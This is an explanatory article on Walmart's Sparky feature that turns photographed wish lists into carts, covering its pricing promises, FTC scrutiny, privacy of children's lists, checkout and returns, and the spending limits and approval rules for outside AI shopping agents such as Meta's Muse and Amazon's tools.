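The promise concerns personalized pricing, which means setting a price for one customer from data about that customer. If Sparky learned from a list that a parent needed a certain doll by Friday, Furner's promise would bar Walmart from charging that parent more for it because of that information. Prices can still change for everyone, and Furner wrote that Walmart lowers them when it can pass on savings and sometimes raises them when a product costs more to buy or transport.

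Furner did not promise that Sparky would choose the cheapest product that matches an item on the list. In Walmart's nine-item example, the Christmas plates and napkins cost $16.99. A plain pack might also work and cost less, but Sparky could choose the festive set without breaking Furner's promise, as long as everyone pays $16.99 for it and the customer can find the plain pack.

Researchers who study online stores use the term "price steering" for when a store shows some customers more expensive products than it shows others. Each product has the same price for everybody, but some people end up with bigger bills. If Sparky chose a product that cost $1 more for each of nine items on a wish list, the cart would cost $9 more, but no single product would look overpriced.

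The promise not to hide cheaper options offers some protection against this, but it is hard to apply to a cart. On a search page, hiding an option means leaving it out or placing it far down the results. A cart normally shows one product per line, so shoppers see no alternatives at first, and it's unclear whether Furner would count that as hiding them. A button that showed cheaper matches beside each product would make the promise much easier to keep and to check.

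"Meets their needs" is also open to interpretation. Any pack of the right size will do for "paper plates" on a wish list, but a parent and a six-year-old may disagree about whether the cheaper doll will do for "a doll". Sparky would have to determine which options meet the shopper's needs before Walmart could say whether it had hidden one.

The cheapest product is not always the best choice. The cheapest pack of plates may contain 500 plates or be too flimsy to hold a meal, and a customer who always buys one brand of trash bags probably wants that brand again. It would help if Sparky gave a reason for each choice, such as "you bought this before" or "lowest price for 50 plates". Walmart's example includes a reason like this for the trash bags, but no explanation for the price of the plates.

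### The dispute over Walmart's pricing technology

Furner's letter came amid criticism of Walmart's digital shelf labels, small screens that let a store change its prices from a central system. Dina reports that about 2,300 of Walmart's US stores had the labels in March, and that Walmart expected them in every store within a year. Critics worry that the labels would make it easy to change prices quickly or to tailor them using customers' data. Walmart responds in *Pricing*, an overview of its approach, that the labels change how it shows prices, not how it sets them.

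On October 5, Dan Bartlett, Walmart's head of corporate affairs, wrote to Lindsay Owens, who leads the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative. He accused her of repeatedly misdescribing Walmart's pricing and asked for a correction, James (2026) reports in *Walmart defends pricing practices, again*. Walmart also said it would not renew a patent that could have been used to personalize prices through its scan-and-go technology, which lets customers scan products as they shop. The same day, Compton (2026) reported in *Walmart doubles down on pledge against AI-powered personalized pricing* that Walmart said it would not use AI tools, customer data or shelf labels to decide what an individual shopper pays.

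The patent is weak evidence for either side. Companies patent many ideas they never use, so owning it did not show that Walmart personalized prices. Walmart can still use the idea after giving up the patent, because a patent only gives its owner the right to stop others from using it. Furner's promise is more useful to customers because he said what Walmart will not do.

Outsiders could test part of that promise. Two people with very different purchase histories could photograph the same list, choose the same store and compare prices for any products in both carts. A different price for the same product at the same moment would need an explanation. Steering would be much harder to detect, because Sparky is supposed to use purchase history, which will often be a legitimate reason to give two people different products.

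### What the Federal Trade Commission has proposed and asked for

The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, published a proposed policy on personalized pricing on August 19, 2026. According to Fortune (2026), the agency defines the practice as using personal data to estimate how much an individual consumer is willing to spend. PBS reports that businesses would have to "clearly and conspicuously disclose" the practice and name the types of data they use.

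The policy relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. According to the House Oversight Committee's *Letter to FTC Ferguson 9.9.2026* (2026), if consumers reasonably expect that a price won't depend on their personal data, a company that uses the data without clearly telling them may be breaking the law. The FTC does not propose to ban personalized pricing. The blog of Prospyr, a software company, quotes the agency's statement that Congress has not given it the authority to prohibit the practice in all circumstances.

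Both the proposed policy and Furner's promise are mainly about prices, so they leave gaps where Sparky chooses between products:

| What could happen to "paper plates" | Furner's promise | FTC's proposed policy |
|---|---|---|
| One customer pays more than another for the same pack because of personal data | Rules it out | Requires disclosure |
| Sparky hides a cheaper pack that would do | Rules it out | Does not cover it if everyone sees the same prices |
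| Sparky picks a more expensive pack, and cheaper ones are easy to find | Allows it | Does not cover it if everyone sees the same prices |
| Sparky picks a pack because its maker paid | Does not address it directly | Does not address it, though general rules against disguised advertising could apply |

The National Retail Federation, a trade group that represents Walmart and other retailers, responded cautiously to the proposal. According to PBS, the group said retailers want to keep offering incentives such as loyalty programs. The FTC first gave the public 30 days to comment and later extended the period to November 21.

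On October 28, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered nine companies to document the data, tools and procedures they use to set or adjust prices. *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"* (James, 2026), a Newsweek report, lists them as Walmart, Target, Instacart, DoorDash, Uber, Lyft, Delta, United and JetBlue. The FTC also wants to know how the ride and delivery companies decide what to pay their workers.

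The FTC's inquiry is a market study under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, though some news reports call it an investigation. Section 6(b) lets the agency gather information without a specific law enforcement purpose, so the order to Walmart does not in itself mean the FTC suspects the company of breaking the law. The companies must answer within 45 days of receiving their orders, and the FTC can ask a federal court to compel any that refuse. If Walmart received its order on the day of the announcement, its answer is due around December 12.

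*FTC orders Walmart, Delta and others to share how they use personal data* (Durbin, 2026) includes responses to the news from Delta, JetBlue and Instacart. For Walmart, it instead cites Furner's September statement that the company does not and will not use income, shopping history or willingness to pay to set prices.

Neither Durbin's report nor the FTC's description of the study, as quoted in the press, mentions Sparky, but the study could still cover it. *FTC to probe major companies over personalized pricing and pay* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the agency as asking whether prices vary because of "analysis of personal data by superintelligence algorithms". "Superintelligence" is the US government's current term for AI in general. The study would cover Sparky if Walmart used conversations with it to set prices, but much of what Sparky does may fall outside the study if Walmart uses those conversations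 only to choose products, as Furner's promise implies.

A preliminary FTC report in January 2025 found that grocers, clothing companies and others were using outside firms to help tailor online prices, with data that included shoppers' locations, browsing histories and how long they left products in their carts. Andrew Ferguson, who became FTC chairman soon afterward, has called that report rushed and said the agency should have asked the companies themselves, as it is now doing.

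A parent may have Sparky fill a cart in November and wait for payday before ordering. A retailer could infer from the delay that the parent is short of money or comparing prices elsewhere. Furner has promised that Walmart won't use such information to raise the parent's price. The promise doesn't cover other uses, such as deciding when to send a reminder.

### What a photographed list can reveal

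Sparky needs some personal data, such as past purchases and the customer's usual store. But a photograph of a family's list can contain much more than Sparky needs to find the products.

A child's letter to Santa may include their full name, age, school, home address and siblings' names. A gift list can show who is in the family and roughly how much the writer plans to spend on each person. Clothing sizes, a book about divorce or a request for sugar-free candy reveal more private details. A photo of the list may also show items next to it, such as a prescription bottle or a school form. An export from the Notes app leaves out the background but can still include names and private remarks.

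COPPA, the US law on children's online privacy, covers personal information that online services collect from children under 13. It generally does not apply when a parent uploads a child's letter, because the information then comes from an adult.

Under Furner's commitments, customers can decide whether to share extra details, and Walmart promises not to use what they share to raise prices. None of the three commitments limits how long Walmart may keep the photo, or whether it may use the contents to train AI models or target ads. The company's privacy notice is the place to check for those terms. Such notices usually cover a whole business and permit more uses of data than any one feature involves, so a broad permission to use customers' images would not show that Sparky uses a child's letter for advertising.

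Whether Walmart uses wish lists for advertising is the question that most needs a clear answer, because the company already uses shopper data to sell ads. According to PPC Land, Walmart's data helps advertisers reach people on other companies' sites through a partnership with the advertising firm The Trade Desk. Walmart can also connect the ads people see with what they later buy online and in its stores. A wish list would be valuable for advertising because it shows what a household plans to buy.

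Other companies use conversations with AI for ads. Meta announced in October 2025 that, starting that December, it would use people's exchanges with its AI features to personalize ads and content. This shows that the practice is commercially realistic, but it is not evidence that Walmart does the same with Sparky.

Parents can avoid most of the risk by giving Sparky less personal information. They can fold the letter to hide the name and address, crop the photo to show only the list, or type the items into a new note and export that. A search for a red bike doesn't require the child's name, though the child's age and height are worth including.

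## Where the customer confirms the order

After Sparky turns a list into products, the customer still has to open the cart, go through Walmart's checkout and place the order. Under Walmart's (2026) terms of use, customers agree to accept and pay for the products when they confirm the purchase at the end of checkout, so photographing a list or reading Sparky's suggestions doesn't commit them to buying anything.

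The research firm Bernstein tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Amazon's Alexa and Sparky, and none could complete a purchase unsupervised, according to the summary in *Walmart's Sparky Delivers Transaction-Ready Precision but Lacks Assortment Breadth*. Different rules may apply to outside agents such as Meta's Muse AI, which can now shop at Walmart, according to Tom's Guide's *Walmart now lets Meta Muse AI do your Black Friday shopping*.

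### Whether Sparky fills the cart or suggests products

Walmart's own material is unclear on whether the products enter the cart at once. In its announcement, Walmart promises a "Ready to Go Shopping Cart", and Silberstein describes the result in nearly the same words. In the sample exchange, however, Sparky presents a "shopping list" and writes that it "recommended options". Rijo writes that the new features lead to a "product module", a panel of products inside the conversation. Shoppers usually have to tap something in such a panel to add a product to the cart.

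Walmart has used both designs before. When Sparky launched in 2025, customers added the recommended products to the cart themselves. With the earlier *Text to Shop* (2022), customers texted the names of items, which went straight into the cart. They could swap items there before checking out.

The evidence doesn't show for certain which design the list feature uses. The sample reply reads more like a proposal that the customer accepts, perhaps with one tap for the whole list. Customers can check by opening the cart before they tap anything in Sparky's reply.

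If Sparky waits for the customer to tap before it adds products to the cart, the customer gets an extra chance to reject a product. If it adds them without a tap, they are mixed in with whatever was already there, and a parent who had been saving other gifts in the cart would have to sort out which products came from the list. In both cases the customer reaches checkout before paying.

On Walmart's Canadian site, out-of-stock products have no "Add to Cart" button, according to *Checkout basics*. If the American site works the same way, the Glad trash bags in the sample exchange cannot be in the cart. A customer who misses Sparky's sentence about them could check out with an unfamiliar brand or no trash bags.

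### The steps at checkout

The part of Walmart's announcement that Ohlemeier reprints doesn't show or mention a checkout screen, so the steps below come from Walmart's ordinary checkout. A cart filled by Sparky presumably goes through the same process. The closest comparison is the meal-planning service eMeals, whose customers also arrive at Walmart with a cart built from a list.

The guide *Order Groceries Online from Walmart on Android* describes tapping the cart icon, changing quantities and removing unwanted items before checkout. A customer can replace a product by removing it and searching for another. Walmart hasn't shown whether the cart displays the customer's original words beside each product. If it doesn't, the customer needs the paper list to check the cart against it.

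Walmart warns in its terms that its AI features may misunderstand what a customer submitted, and tells customers to verify the results before buying. ConductAtlas, a service that monitors companies' terms, counts similar clauses on 211 of 343 platforms in *User Must Verify AI Output Before Acting*.

The customer also needs to check the total at checkout, which includes estimated taxes and any delivery charge. Walmart states that a price given by its AI features is not an offer to sell at that price, so the $64.21 in Sparky's sample reply doesn't bind the company.

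Before ordering, customers can decide what should happen if an item sells out. Walmart's *Preselect your order substitutions* lists three options for each item: accept the best match, name a specific replacement, or refuse any substitute. Customers reach these options through a link to review or edit their preferences, which someone in a hurry could easily miss.

According to eMeals' *How do you complete grocery check with Walmart?*, the customer opens the cart, continues to checkout, selects a time, and either confirms the pickup location or switches to delivery. By this point, Sparky has already checked stock at the customer's usual store. Choosing a different store can change both the prices and what is in stock, because Walmart charges the prices of the store that packs the order.

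**Delivery address.** Walmart delivers from stores only to addresses saved in the customer's account. A family spending Christmas with grandparents would have to add the grandparents' address first. Nothing Walmart has published about the list feature suggests that Sparky reads an address from the list or chooses one.

**Choosing a payment method.** When customers enter a card, they authorize Walmart to store it and charge it for purchases made through their account. Walmart hasn't shown Sparky choosing between cards. A stored card speeds up checkout, but it also makes it easier for a child using a parent's phone to place an order. Walmart holds customers responsible for their account's security and accepts no liability for losses from unauthorized use.

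In the eMeals instructions, the customer then clicks "place order", which commits them to pay. A confirmation screen shows the order number, the store's location and the pickup time.

### Who makes each decision

The table breaks down a purchase that starts with a photographed list. "Sparky, subject to change" means Sparky chooses first and the customer can change that choice before ordering.

| Decision | Who makes it | Comment |
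|---|---|---|
| What is wanted | Customer | The writer of the list may be a child rather than the person who pays |
| Which product | Sparky, subject to change | Past purchases guide the choice where they fit |
| Which other products to pass over | Sparky | The customer sees them only by searching |
| Quantity | Customer, if the list gives one; otherwise Sparky, subject to change | Pack size also affects how much arrives |
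| Store | Sparky, subject to change | Sparky starts from the usual store |
| Pickup or delivery, and time | Customer | Part of ordinary checkout |
| Delivery address | Customer | Must be in the account for store deliveries |
| Payment method | Customer | Walmart may already have a card on file |
| Placing the order | Customer | Commits the customer to pay |

Sparky mostly influences the rows about products. The customer can change any product choice in the cart, but must first notice that it is a bad one, and the cart normally doesn't show the products Sparky evaluated but didn't select.

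Customers also give Walmart permission to use their photo when they upload it, well before checkout. ConductAtlas' *Walmart Terms of Use* summarizes a revision dated September 9, 2026, which lets Walmart use content that customers submit for AI training. That license is perpetual and irrevocable, even if the customer later empties the cart. In the May version of the terms, Walmart told customers not to share personal data with its AI features. That advice is hard to reconcile with inviting them to photograph children's Christmas lists, which often have names on them.

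### What can change after the order

For most orders, Walmart does not charge the customer until the order ships, though a bank may hold the amount in the meantime. Walmart charges gift cards and PayPal when the customer places the order.

Customers have some time to correct mistakes. According to a Canadian Walmart help page, they can add or remove items, change quantities, and allow or refuse substitutions until a cutoff time shown in their purchase history. They can't edit Express orders, only cancel them before they ship. Walmart promotes Sparky partly with delivery in as little as 30 minutes. If the Express rule also applies in the United States, customers who choose the fastest delivery have the least chance to fix a wrong product.

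Other details are harder to change:

- **Pickup or delivery.** A copy of Walmart's American help text, *Pickup and Delivery Changes and Exceptions*, rules out switching between the two after checkout, unless Walmart offers the switch because a delivery is late.
- **Time.** The same text lets customers reschedule once.
- **Address.** The Canadian page rules out changing a shipping address after ordering. *Edit or Cancel an Order*, an unofficial copy of what appears to be Walmart's help text, allows an address change while Walmart is still preparing the order. The first rule may cover parcels and the second deliveries from a store.
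- **Fees.** The unofficial copy also mentions a charge on orders under $35. The sample cart would fall below that if the customer removed more than $29.21 worth of products.

Walmart can change the order too. It doesn't treat its order confirmation as acceptance of the order, and it reserves the right to cancel if a price or stock listing was wrong. A parent who orders the last dinosaur in the store could still have the order canceled if no one can find it on the shelf.

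#### Substitutions by store staff

When an item has sold out, the employee who gathers the order, whom Walmart calls a personal shopper, may replace it. *How Walmart is Using A.I. To Make Smarter Substitutions* (Venkatesan, 2021) describes AI software that helps customers and personal shoppers pick a replacement. AI can therefore influence the choice of a product twice, first when Sparky reads the wish list and again when the store runs out.

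Customers who turn on notifications can approve or reject a replacement while the employee is still shopping. Walmart suggests that customers consider refusing substitutions for gifts. This makes sense for a Christmas list, because a similar toy may disappoint, and leaving the toy out of the order gives the parent time to look for it elsewhere. It makes less sense for paper plates on a party list, because the host probably needs plates of some kind.

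Walmart can replace foods bought through WIC, the federal nutrition program for women, infants and children, only if the shopper chose a substitute for each item when ordering (Washington State Department of Health, 2025).

Walmart's pages are inconsistent about who pays the difference when a substitute costs more. Under its terms, Walmart charges the price of the item the customer receives. On its substitutions page, Walmart mentions a possible policy of no extra charge but doesn't say when it applies. A reader of the deals site Hip2Save reported seeing a notice on a recent delivery order that Walmart would charge the substitute's price. Customers who want to be certain of the total can refuse substitutes or name a replacement at a price they accept.

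Rejecting a substitute is easier at pickup than on delivery. After checking the app and its help text, a Hip2Save staff member wrote that customers can hand a substitute back at pickup, but a delivery driver can't take it away. Delivery customers have to start a return instead.

#### Returns

Walmart normally gives holiday shoppers extra time to return purchases. Last season, customers had until January 31, 2026, to return most items bought from October 1 through December 31, according to the radio station 101 The Eagle. ConsumerAffairs' *Walmart's return policy simplified* describes the extension as annual. If Walmart repeats the extension, a shopper who buys a toy from a list photographed this November could return it well after Christmas.

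Walmart won't take back some items, including trading cards and gift cards, according to ConsumerAffairs. A child who writes only "cards" could mean a deck for playing Go Fish, and a parent who doesn't notice trading cards in the cart instead could be unable to return them.

Marketplace sellers, the outside companies that sell on Walmart's site, set their own policies. Walmart's *Free Returns* warns that some charge restocking fees of up to 20%, mainly on luxury and bulky items. Walmart hasn't said whether Sparky prioritizes Walmart's own stock over theirs when it fills a cart, so it's worth checking who sells anything expensive.

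### How much protection confirmation gives

The final click protects customers only if they notice what is wrong. At the earlier illustrative rate of 95% accuracy per line, with independent mistakes, about 63% of nine-line carts would be entirely right, about 30% would contain exactly one wrong product, and 7% would contain more. Most faulty carts would therefore have one wrong product among eight right ones.

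Checking helps a great deal, even when it is imperfect. Let *a* be Sparky's accuracy per line and *c* the share of wrong products that the customer notices and fixes. The chance that an order of nine lines is entirely right is

(1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *c*))⁹

| Accuracy per line | Customer catches no mistakes | Customer catches half | Customer catches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 63% | 80% | 96% |
| 99% | 91% | 96% | 99% |

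If Sparky is 95% accurate, a careful customer reduces the share of faulty orders from 37% to about 4%. Nobody has published Sparky's real accuracy or the share of its mistakes that customers catch. Research on two related habits gives some idea of what share they catch.

#### Keeping what is already chosen

People tend to keep an option that someone else has selected for them. *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 studies with 73,675 participants and found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations (*d* = 0.68), roughly enough to raise the share of people who end up with an option from one half to three quarters. Defaults had stronger effects in consumer decisions and when people took the default as a recommendation. Both conditions apply to a cart containing Sparky's "recommended options".

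The true average effect of defaults may be smaller, because journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect. *No Evidence for Nudging After Adjusting for Publication Bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) corrected for this in a large collection of experiments on nudges, which are changes in how a choice is presented, and the average effect fell from about 0.4 to 0.04. That collection covered many techniques besides defaults, so the correction doesn't necessarily apply to defaults alone. Results for defaults also varied widely, and in two of the 58 studies people moved away from the preselected option.

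Most customers who keep Sparky's default paper plates probably don't care which plates they get, so the default saves them effort with no downside. The risk is with items the customer would have chosen differently in a store. A parent who would have compared three dolls there may accept the one in the cart because it looks reasonable.

#### Checking a machine's work

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a computer's suggestion. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) reviewed the evidence in *Automation Bias*, focusing on software that advises doctors. When the software's advice was wrong, its users were 26% more likely to make a wrong decision than people working without it. If 20% of unaided decisions were wrong, for example, bad advice would raise that to about 25%. The users were often trained professionals with serious reasons to be careful. Shoppers have less at stake,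 but they know more about what they want than a doctor knows about a patient's undiagnosed illness.

Rare mistakes are especially easy to miss. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had volunteers look for a tool among pictures of other objects, a task modeled on baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

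If something similar happens with shopping carts, customers would check their orders less carefully as Sparky improved. If they caught 90% of mistakes when Sparky got 95% of lines right, but only 70% when it got 99% right, the share of nine-line orders with an uncaught mistake would fall from 4.4% to 2.7%. Sparky would make a fifth as many mistakes, but customers would still receive more than half as many faulty orders.

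Finding a tool in a cluttered picture is harder than reading nine product names, so the 30% figure probably overstates what shoppers would miss.

#### The case for trusting the check

The customer's final check arguably works well enough. The cart shows a short set of products with names, pictures and prices. The customer wrote the wish list, or knows the child who did, and can compare it with the cart in a minute or two. They can return most products if they miss a mistake, and a minor error such as the wrong box of trash bags does little harm.

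This is convincing for party supplies and groceries, but gifts are harder because some mistakes don't show in the cart. A customer can see from a picture that Sparky chose a ball instead of a doll, but not that the child already owns the Lego set or that "a big dinosaur" meant the one at a friend's house. A parent may know these things, but an uncle working from a photo of the list probably doesn't, so checking the cart carefully won't help him find the mistake.

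If nobody notices a mistake until the child unwraps the present, a return also comes too late to replace the gift that morning, though the family can get its money back in January. It is better to ask the child's parents about a doubtful item before placing the order, while changing the cart is still free.

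## Shopping agents that can place the order themselves

On October 21, 2026, nine days before it announced Sparky's list feature, Walmart published rules for other companies' AI agents. The rules let a customer allow an outside agent to place orders up to a spending limit without asking each time. With Sparky's list feature, the customer still places the order. Amazon blocks outside agents but offers its own automatic buying. Walmart has already tried one way of selling its products inside ChatGPT and replaced it.

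This fall, several technology companies released agents that can shop. Meta launched Muse in the United States and Canada in September, and people have downloaded it more than 10 million times, according to eNCA's *Walmart welcomes AI agents as Anthropic launches its own* (2026). OpenAI launched Dots, its always-on agents, also in September. On the day of Walmart's announcement, Anthropic released a preview of Claude Duet, which works across a user's apps and can buy things online with the user's approval.

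### Walmart's rules for outside agents

Walmart's *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers* (2026) introduced the Agent Gateway, which connects an agent directly to Walmart's systems, and the Agent Profile, a setting in a customer's Walmart account that controls what one agent may do. It also introduced terms that agents must follow at Walmart and Sam's Club. Walmart says it will block agents that break them.

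Agents could already shop at Walmart by operating the website in a browser. *Walmart lets AI agents buy within customer-set limits* (Rijo, 2026) quotes Walmart calling this "slow and error-prone". The agent also signs in with the customer's password, so a parent who finds a $40 toy in the order history can't tell whether a spouse or the agent ordered it.

The Gateway lets an agent search for products and complete purchases without using the website. KSL's *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers*, a Reuters report, names ChatGPT, Gemini and Muse as assistants that can connect this way. Agent builders need an invitation because the Gateway is still in beta. Customers need only a Walmart account, not a paid Walmart+ membership.

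#### Setup and identification

The customer starts in the agent's own app. The first time the agent shops through the Gateway, Walmart creates a profile for it, and the customer links the profile by signing in to Walmart. The agent then has its own login, so it doesn't need the customer's. Walmart lists the agent's purchases separately, and the customer can cut off its access at any time.

Each agent gets its own profile, so someone who uses both Muse and ChatGPT can give them different permissions. The profile also lets Walmart see which company's software is placing an order and for whom. Other retailers want the same information. Home Depot's chief information officer, Angie Brown, said in PYMNTS's *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (2026) that the company will admit agents that identify themselves and the customer they act for. Home Depot is discussing with Meta how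 Muse should identify itself and its users.

#### Payment and limits

Agents never see the customer's card details. Walmart charges a payment method in the customer's account, and the agent can't switch to another one, according to EconoTimes' *Walmart Prepares AI Shopping Gateway With Customer Purchase Controls* (2026). A malfunctioning or hijacked agent therefore can't copy the card number and use it at another store.

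Customers can approve every purchase or let the agent buy on its own up to a limit they set. Walmart gives $50, $100 and $200 as examples. EconoTimes reports that approval for every purchase is the default, and that Walmart may ask for another confirmation even when an order is within the limit.

Rijo notes that Walmart has not said whether the limit applies to each order, each day or each month, which greatly affects how much an agent can buy without approval. The doll, Lego set and small bike from Walmart's 2024 toy list each cost less than $100 and together cost about $189. If the limit were $100 per order, an agent would need approval to buy all three at once, but not to buy them in three separate orders. If it were $100 per month, the agent would need approval after buying the first one or two.

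#### Responsibility for mistakes

When an agent doesn't act as the customer intended, the customer can use Walmart's returns process. Most toys ordered by mistake can be returned, but the usual exceptions, such as trading cards, presumably still apply.

Disputing the charge with a bank may be a harder way to get the money back. Huxiu's *AI代购这扇门，亚马逊关门沃尔玛开* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, warns that a bank may treat an agent's mistake as a purchase the customer authorized. Card fraud protection mainly covers charges made by someone without permission to use the card. A customer who linked Muse and set a $100 limit did give permission, even if Muse bought the wrong dinosaur.

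Walmart likens an Agent Profile to adding a cardholder to a credit card. The main account holder normally has to pay for what an added cardholder buys, which suggests that the customer would have to pay for what the agent buys. The separate purchase record helps a customer notice an unwanted order quickly, but in a dispute it would also show that the customer had authorized the agent.

It is less clear what the agent's maker would owe the customer. If Muse misread "12-inch" as "21-inch", Walmart would have delivered what Muse ordered, and the mistake would be Meta's. For an inexpensive purchase, the most useful protection is probably Walmart's returns process, which lets the customer return the item without anyone having to settle who was at fault.

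### A purchase through Meta's Muse

PYMNTS's *Walmart Turns to Meta’s Muse to Power Black Friday* (2026) reported on November 24 that Walmart customers can use Muse to find Black Friday deals through the Gateway. They can also ask it to find and compare other Walmart products. The news coverage mostly describes searching, so details of how the purchase works have to come from the rules Walmart published in October, which said that Agent Profiles would arrive within a month.

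Suppose a parent wants the $94 bike with 12-inch wheels from the 2024 toy list. Under those rules, the purchase would go roughly like this:

1. The parent asks Muse for a red bike for a small child, for less than $100.
2. Muse sends a request through the Gateway, and Walmart's systems return a set of products.
3. Muse compares them and proposes one, or picks one if the parent has told it to buy.
4. If this is Muse's first purchase at Walmart, the parent signs in to Walmart and links the new profile.
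5. Walmart provides the price, along with any offers and fees. Agents get the same prices as people.
6. By default, the parent approves the order. If the parent has set a high enough limit, Muse can place the order itself, unless Walmart asks for confirmation.
7. Walmart charges the payment method in the account and lists the bike among Muse's purchases.

Step 6 could surprise a parent who sets a $100 limit. With 8% sales tax, a $94 bike costs $101.52. Muse could buy it on its own only if the limit excludes tax, and Walmart's examples don't show whether it does.

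Muse has less information about the customer than Sparky does. It can't see a customer's Walmart shopping history, according to AiSeek's *Walmart opens Black Friday shopping through Meta’s Muse AI agent* (2026). Walmart says agents may still be able to find a customer's familiar items. One way would be for Muse to request "the usual trash bags" and for Walmart to look up the brand and return only that product. This would reveal only that one purchase to Muse, although an agent that requested enough products could piece together much of the history.

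Walmart also strongly influences what Muse buys. *Your AI Shopping Assistant Chooses From What The Store Hands It* (Manic, 2026) points out that Walmart decides which products Muse can choose from, and that neither shoppers nor sellers can see how Walmart ranks them. If Muse favors products in certain positions, as the agents tested by Allouah, Besbes and colleagues did, the order in which Walmart returns the bikes could affect which one Muse buys.

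An outside agent does have one advantage over Sparky for a wish list, because it can search more than one store. If Walmart sells the dinosaur for $30 and another retailer sells it for $22, Muse could find the lower price, as long as the other retailer allows Muse to search its site.

### What Amazon lets software buy

Amazon blocked the Muse agent in September, and users who tried to shop there with it saw a notice that unauthorized AI agents violate Amazon's conditions of use, eNCA reports. Amazon has also moved to restrict agents from Google and OpenAI.

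Amazon's dispute with the AI company Perplexity began earlier. In a letter of October 31, 2025, Amazon's lawyers accused Perplexity of covertly using its Comet agent in Amazon's store and demanded that Perplexity stop doing so and identify its agents. Amazon sued a few days later. "Covertly" here means without Amazon's knowledge, since the customers had asked Comet to shop for them. The accusation is therefore little evidence of whether customers got things they didn't want.

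Amazon says outside assistants aren't good enough yet and are no easier to use than its own store. Analysts quoted by Huxiu also see a business reason. Neil Saunders of the research firm GlobalData thinks Amazon is protecting its own system and its advertising, which brought in about $68.6 billion in 2025. Greg Buzek, president of the retail research firm IHL Group, says an agent could take Amazon's prices and descriptions without revealing who was shopping or why they chose a product. Brands also have less reason to pay for a place on a search page that only software reads.

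Walmart also sells advertising, so it takes some of the same risk by opening its store to agents. But it has less to lose, because Walmart Connect's revenue in 2024 was less than a tenth of Amazon's advertising revenue in 2025. The Gateway also lets Walmart see each agent's requests and decide what to send back, and it could do neither if customers took their lists to another store.

#### Amazon's own automatic buying

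Amazon's own tools can still buy for customers. In November 2025, it added automatic buying to Rufus. A customer chooses a product and a target price. If the price falls to the target, Amazon places the order using the customer's default card and address and sends a notification. At launch, the feature was for members of Prime, Amazon's paid membership, who could cancel an order for free within 24 hours. Amazon now promotes an assistant called Alexa for Shopping, and these conditions may have changed.

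Automatic buying suits a wish list once a parent knows exactly what the child wants. The parent can pick the Lego set in November, set a target price of $55 and leave the agent to order it. The main risk is that the price never falls far enough and the parent has no present by December 24. The parent might also buy the set for less elsewhere, forget to cancel the request and end up with two.

Amazon also has a feature called Buy for Me, in which its software buys products from other companies' websites, although Amazon keeps those companies' agents out of its own store. When Amazon introduced the feature in 2025, the customer had to check the product, address, delivery cost and payment method in Amazon's app for each order and then tap to place it. The software then filled in the other store's checkout.

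### Walmart's trial of checkout in ChatGPT

Walmart (2025) announced on October 14, 2025, that it was working with OpenAI on shopping in ChatGPT. Customers would be able to buy from Walmart without leaving the conversation, according to the release reprinted in Retail IT Insights as *Walmart Partners With Openai To Create AI-First Shopping Experiences* (2025). The trial used OpenAI's Instant Checkout, launched that September. The Decoder's *"Agentic commerce" is Walmart's new way* explains that customers would search in conversation and buy at once, without the usual results page or a shopping cart.

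The customer still confirmed each purchase, so ChatGPT could not spend money on its own, but the confirmation took place in the chat window instead of at Walmart's checkout. The trial removed the cart, which would have made a wish list harder to manage. Instant Checkout at first handled one product per purchase, so Walmart's nine-item example would have taken nine purchases. The customer would have had no single page on which to compare the products with the list, notice a missing item or check the total.

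Customers completed few of these purchases. In March 2026, Walmart executive Daniel Danker said that products sold directly inside ChatGPT had a conversion rate (the share of shoppers who buy) about a third as high as that of products that sent customers to Walmart's website. The two groups contained different products, which may explain some of the difference. Still, if extra checkout steps were the main thing keeping people from buying, one would expect the products sold inside ChatGPT to have the higher rate.

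Walmart replaced the trial with a Sparky-powered app inside ChatGPT. Payments Dive reports that customers find products in ChatGPT and then move into a Walmart environment, where they can link their account, use loyalty benefits and pay. OpenAI said the first version of Instant Checkout had not been flexible enough, and that it would let stores use their own checkouts while it focused on helping people find products.

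Within about half a year, the final step moved back to Walmart. This suggests that shoppers value a cart, a saved address and a familiar checkout more than saving a click or two. The trial never offered to let software order for customers, so it doesn't show that they dislike the idea.

### Approving each order or approving a rule

These arrangements differ most in what the customer has agreed to by the time the store takes the money:

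| Arrangement | What the customer approves | What the software can decide without asking |
|---|---|---|
| Sparky's list feature | Each order | Which products to propose |
| Outside agent at Walmart, default setting | Each order | Which products to propose |
| Outside agent at Walmart with a spending limit | A maximum amount | Product, quantity and time of purchase |
| Amazon's automatic buying | One product and a target price | Time of purchase |
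| Amazon's Buy for Me | Each order | How to complete the other store's checkout |
| Instant Checkout in ChatGPT (replaced) | Each purchase | Which products to show |
| Walmart's app in ChatGPT | Each order, at Walmart's checkout | Which products to show |

All of them require at least one of the two kinds of approval before software can buy. The closest case to buying without approval is an agent that signs in to a store with the customer's password and has only a vague instruction, such as "get the kids what they want". The store can't enforce a limit on the agent because it can't tell the agent from the customer, so any safeguards have to come from the agent's maker. Claude Duet, for example, asks for approval before it buys.

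Customers set both Amazon's target price and Walmart's spending limit in advance. A customer who sets a target price has already chosen the Lego set, so the software can only decide when to buy it. Walmart's spending limit caps the loss, but an agent could still buy the wrong Lego set, or two of them, without exceeding it.

#### The case for a rule

A rule saves the most time on things people buy again and again, such as laundry detergent, because few people want to approve the same purchase every month. In an interview with Digital Commerce 360, Danker called agent purchases "a more sophisticated version" of the subscriptions and repeat orders that customers already use.

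Rules also help when timing matters. A popular toy may go on sale at 3 a.m. and sell out by breakfast, and an agent that has to wait for approval will miss it. Amazon designed its feature for this situation.

#### The case for approving each order

Approval lets the customer catch a mistake before paying, which is easier than returning a product or arguing with a bank. It also makes disputes simpler, because a customer who required approval for every order has a clear complaint if one goes through without it. The complaint is weaker if the customer set a $200 limit and the agent spent $180 on the wrong things, since the setting allowed the purchase.

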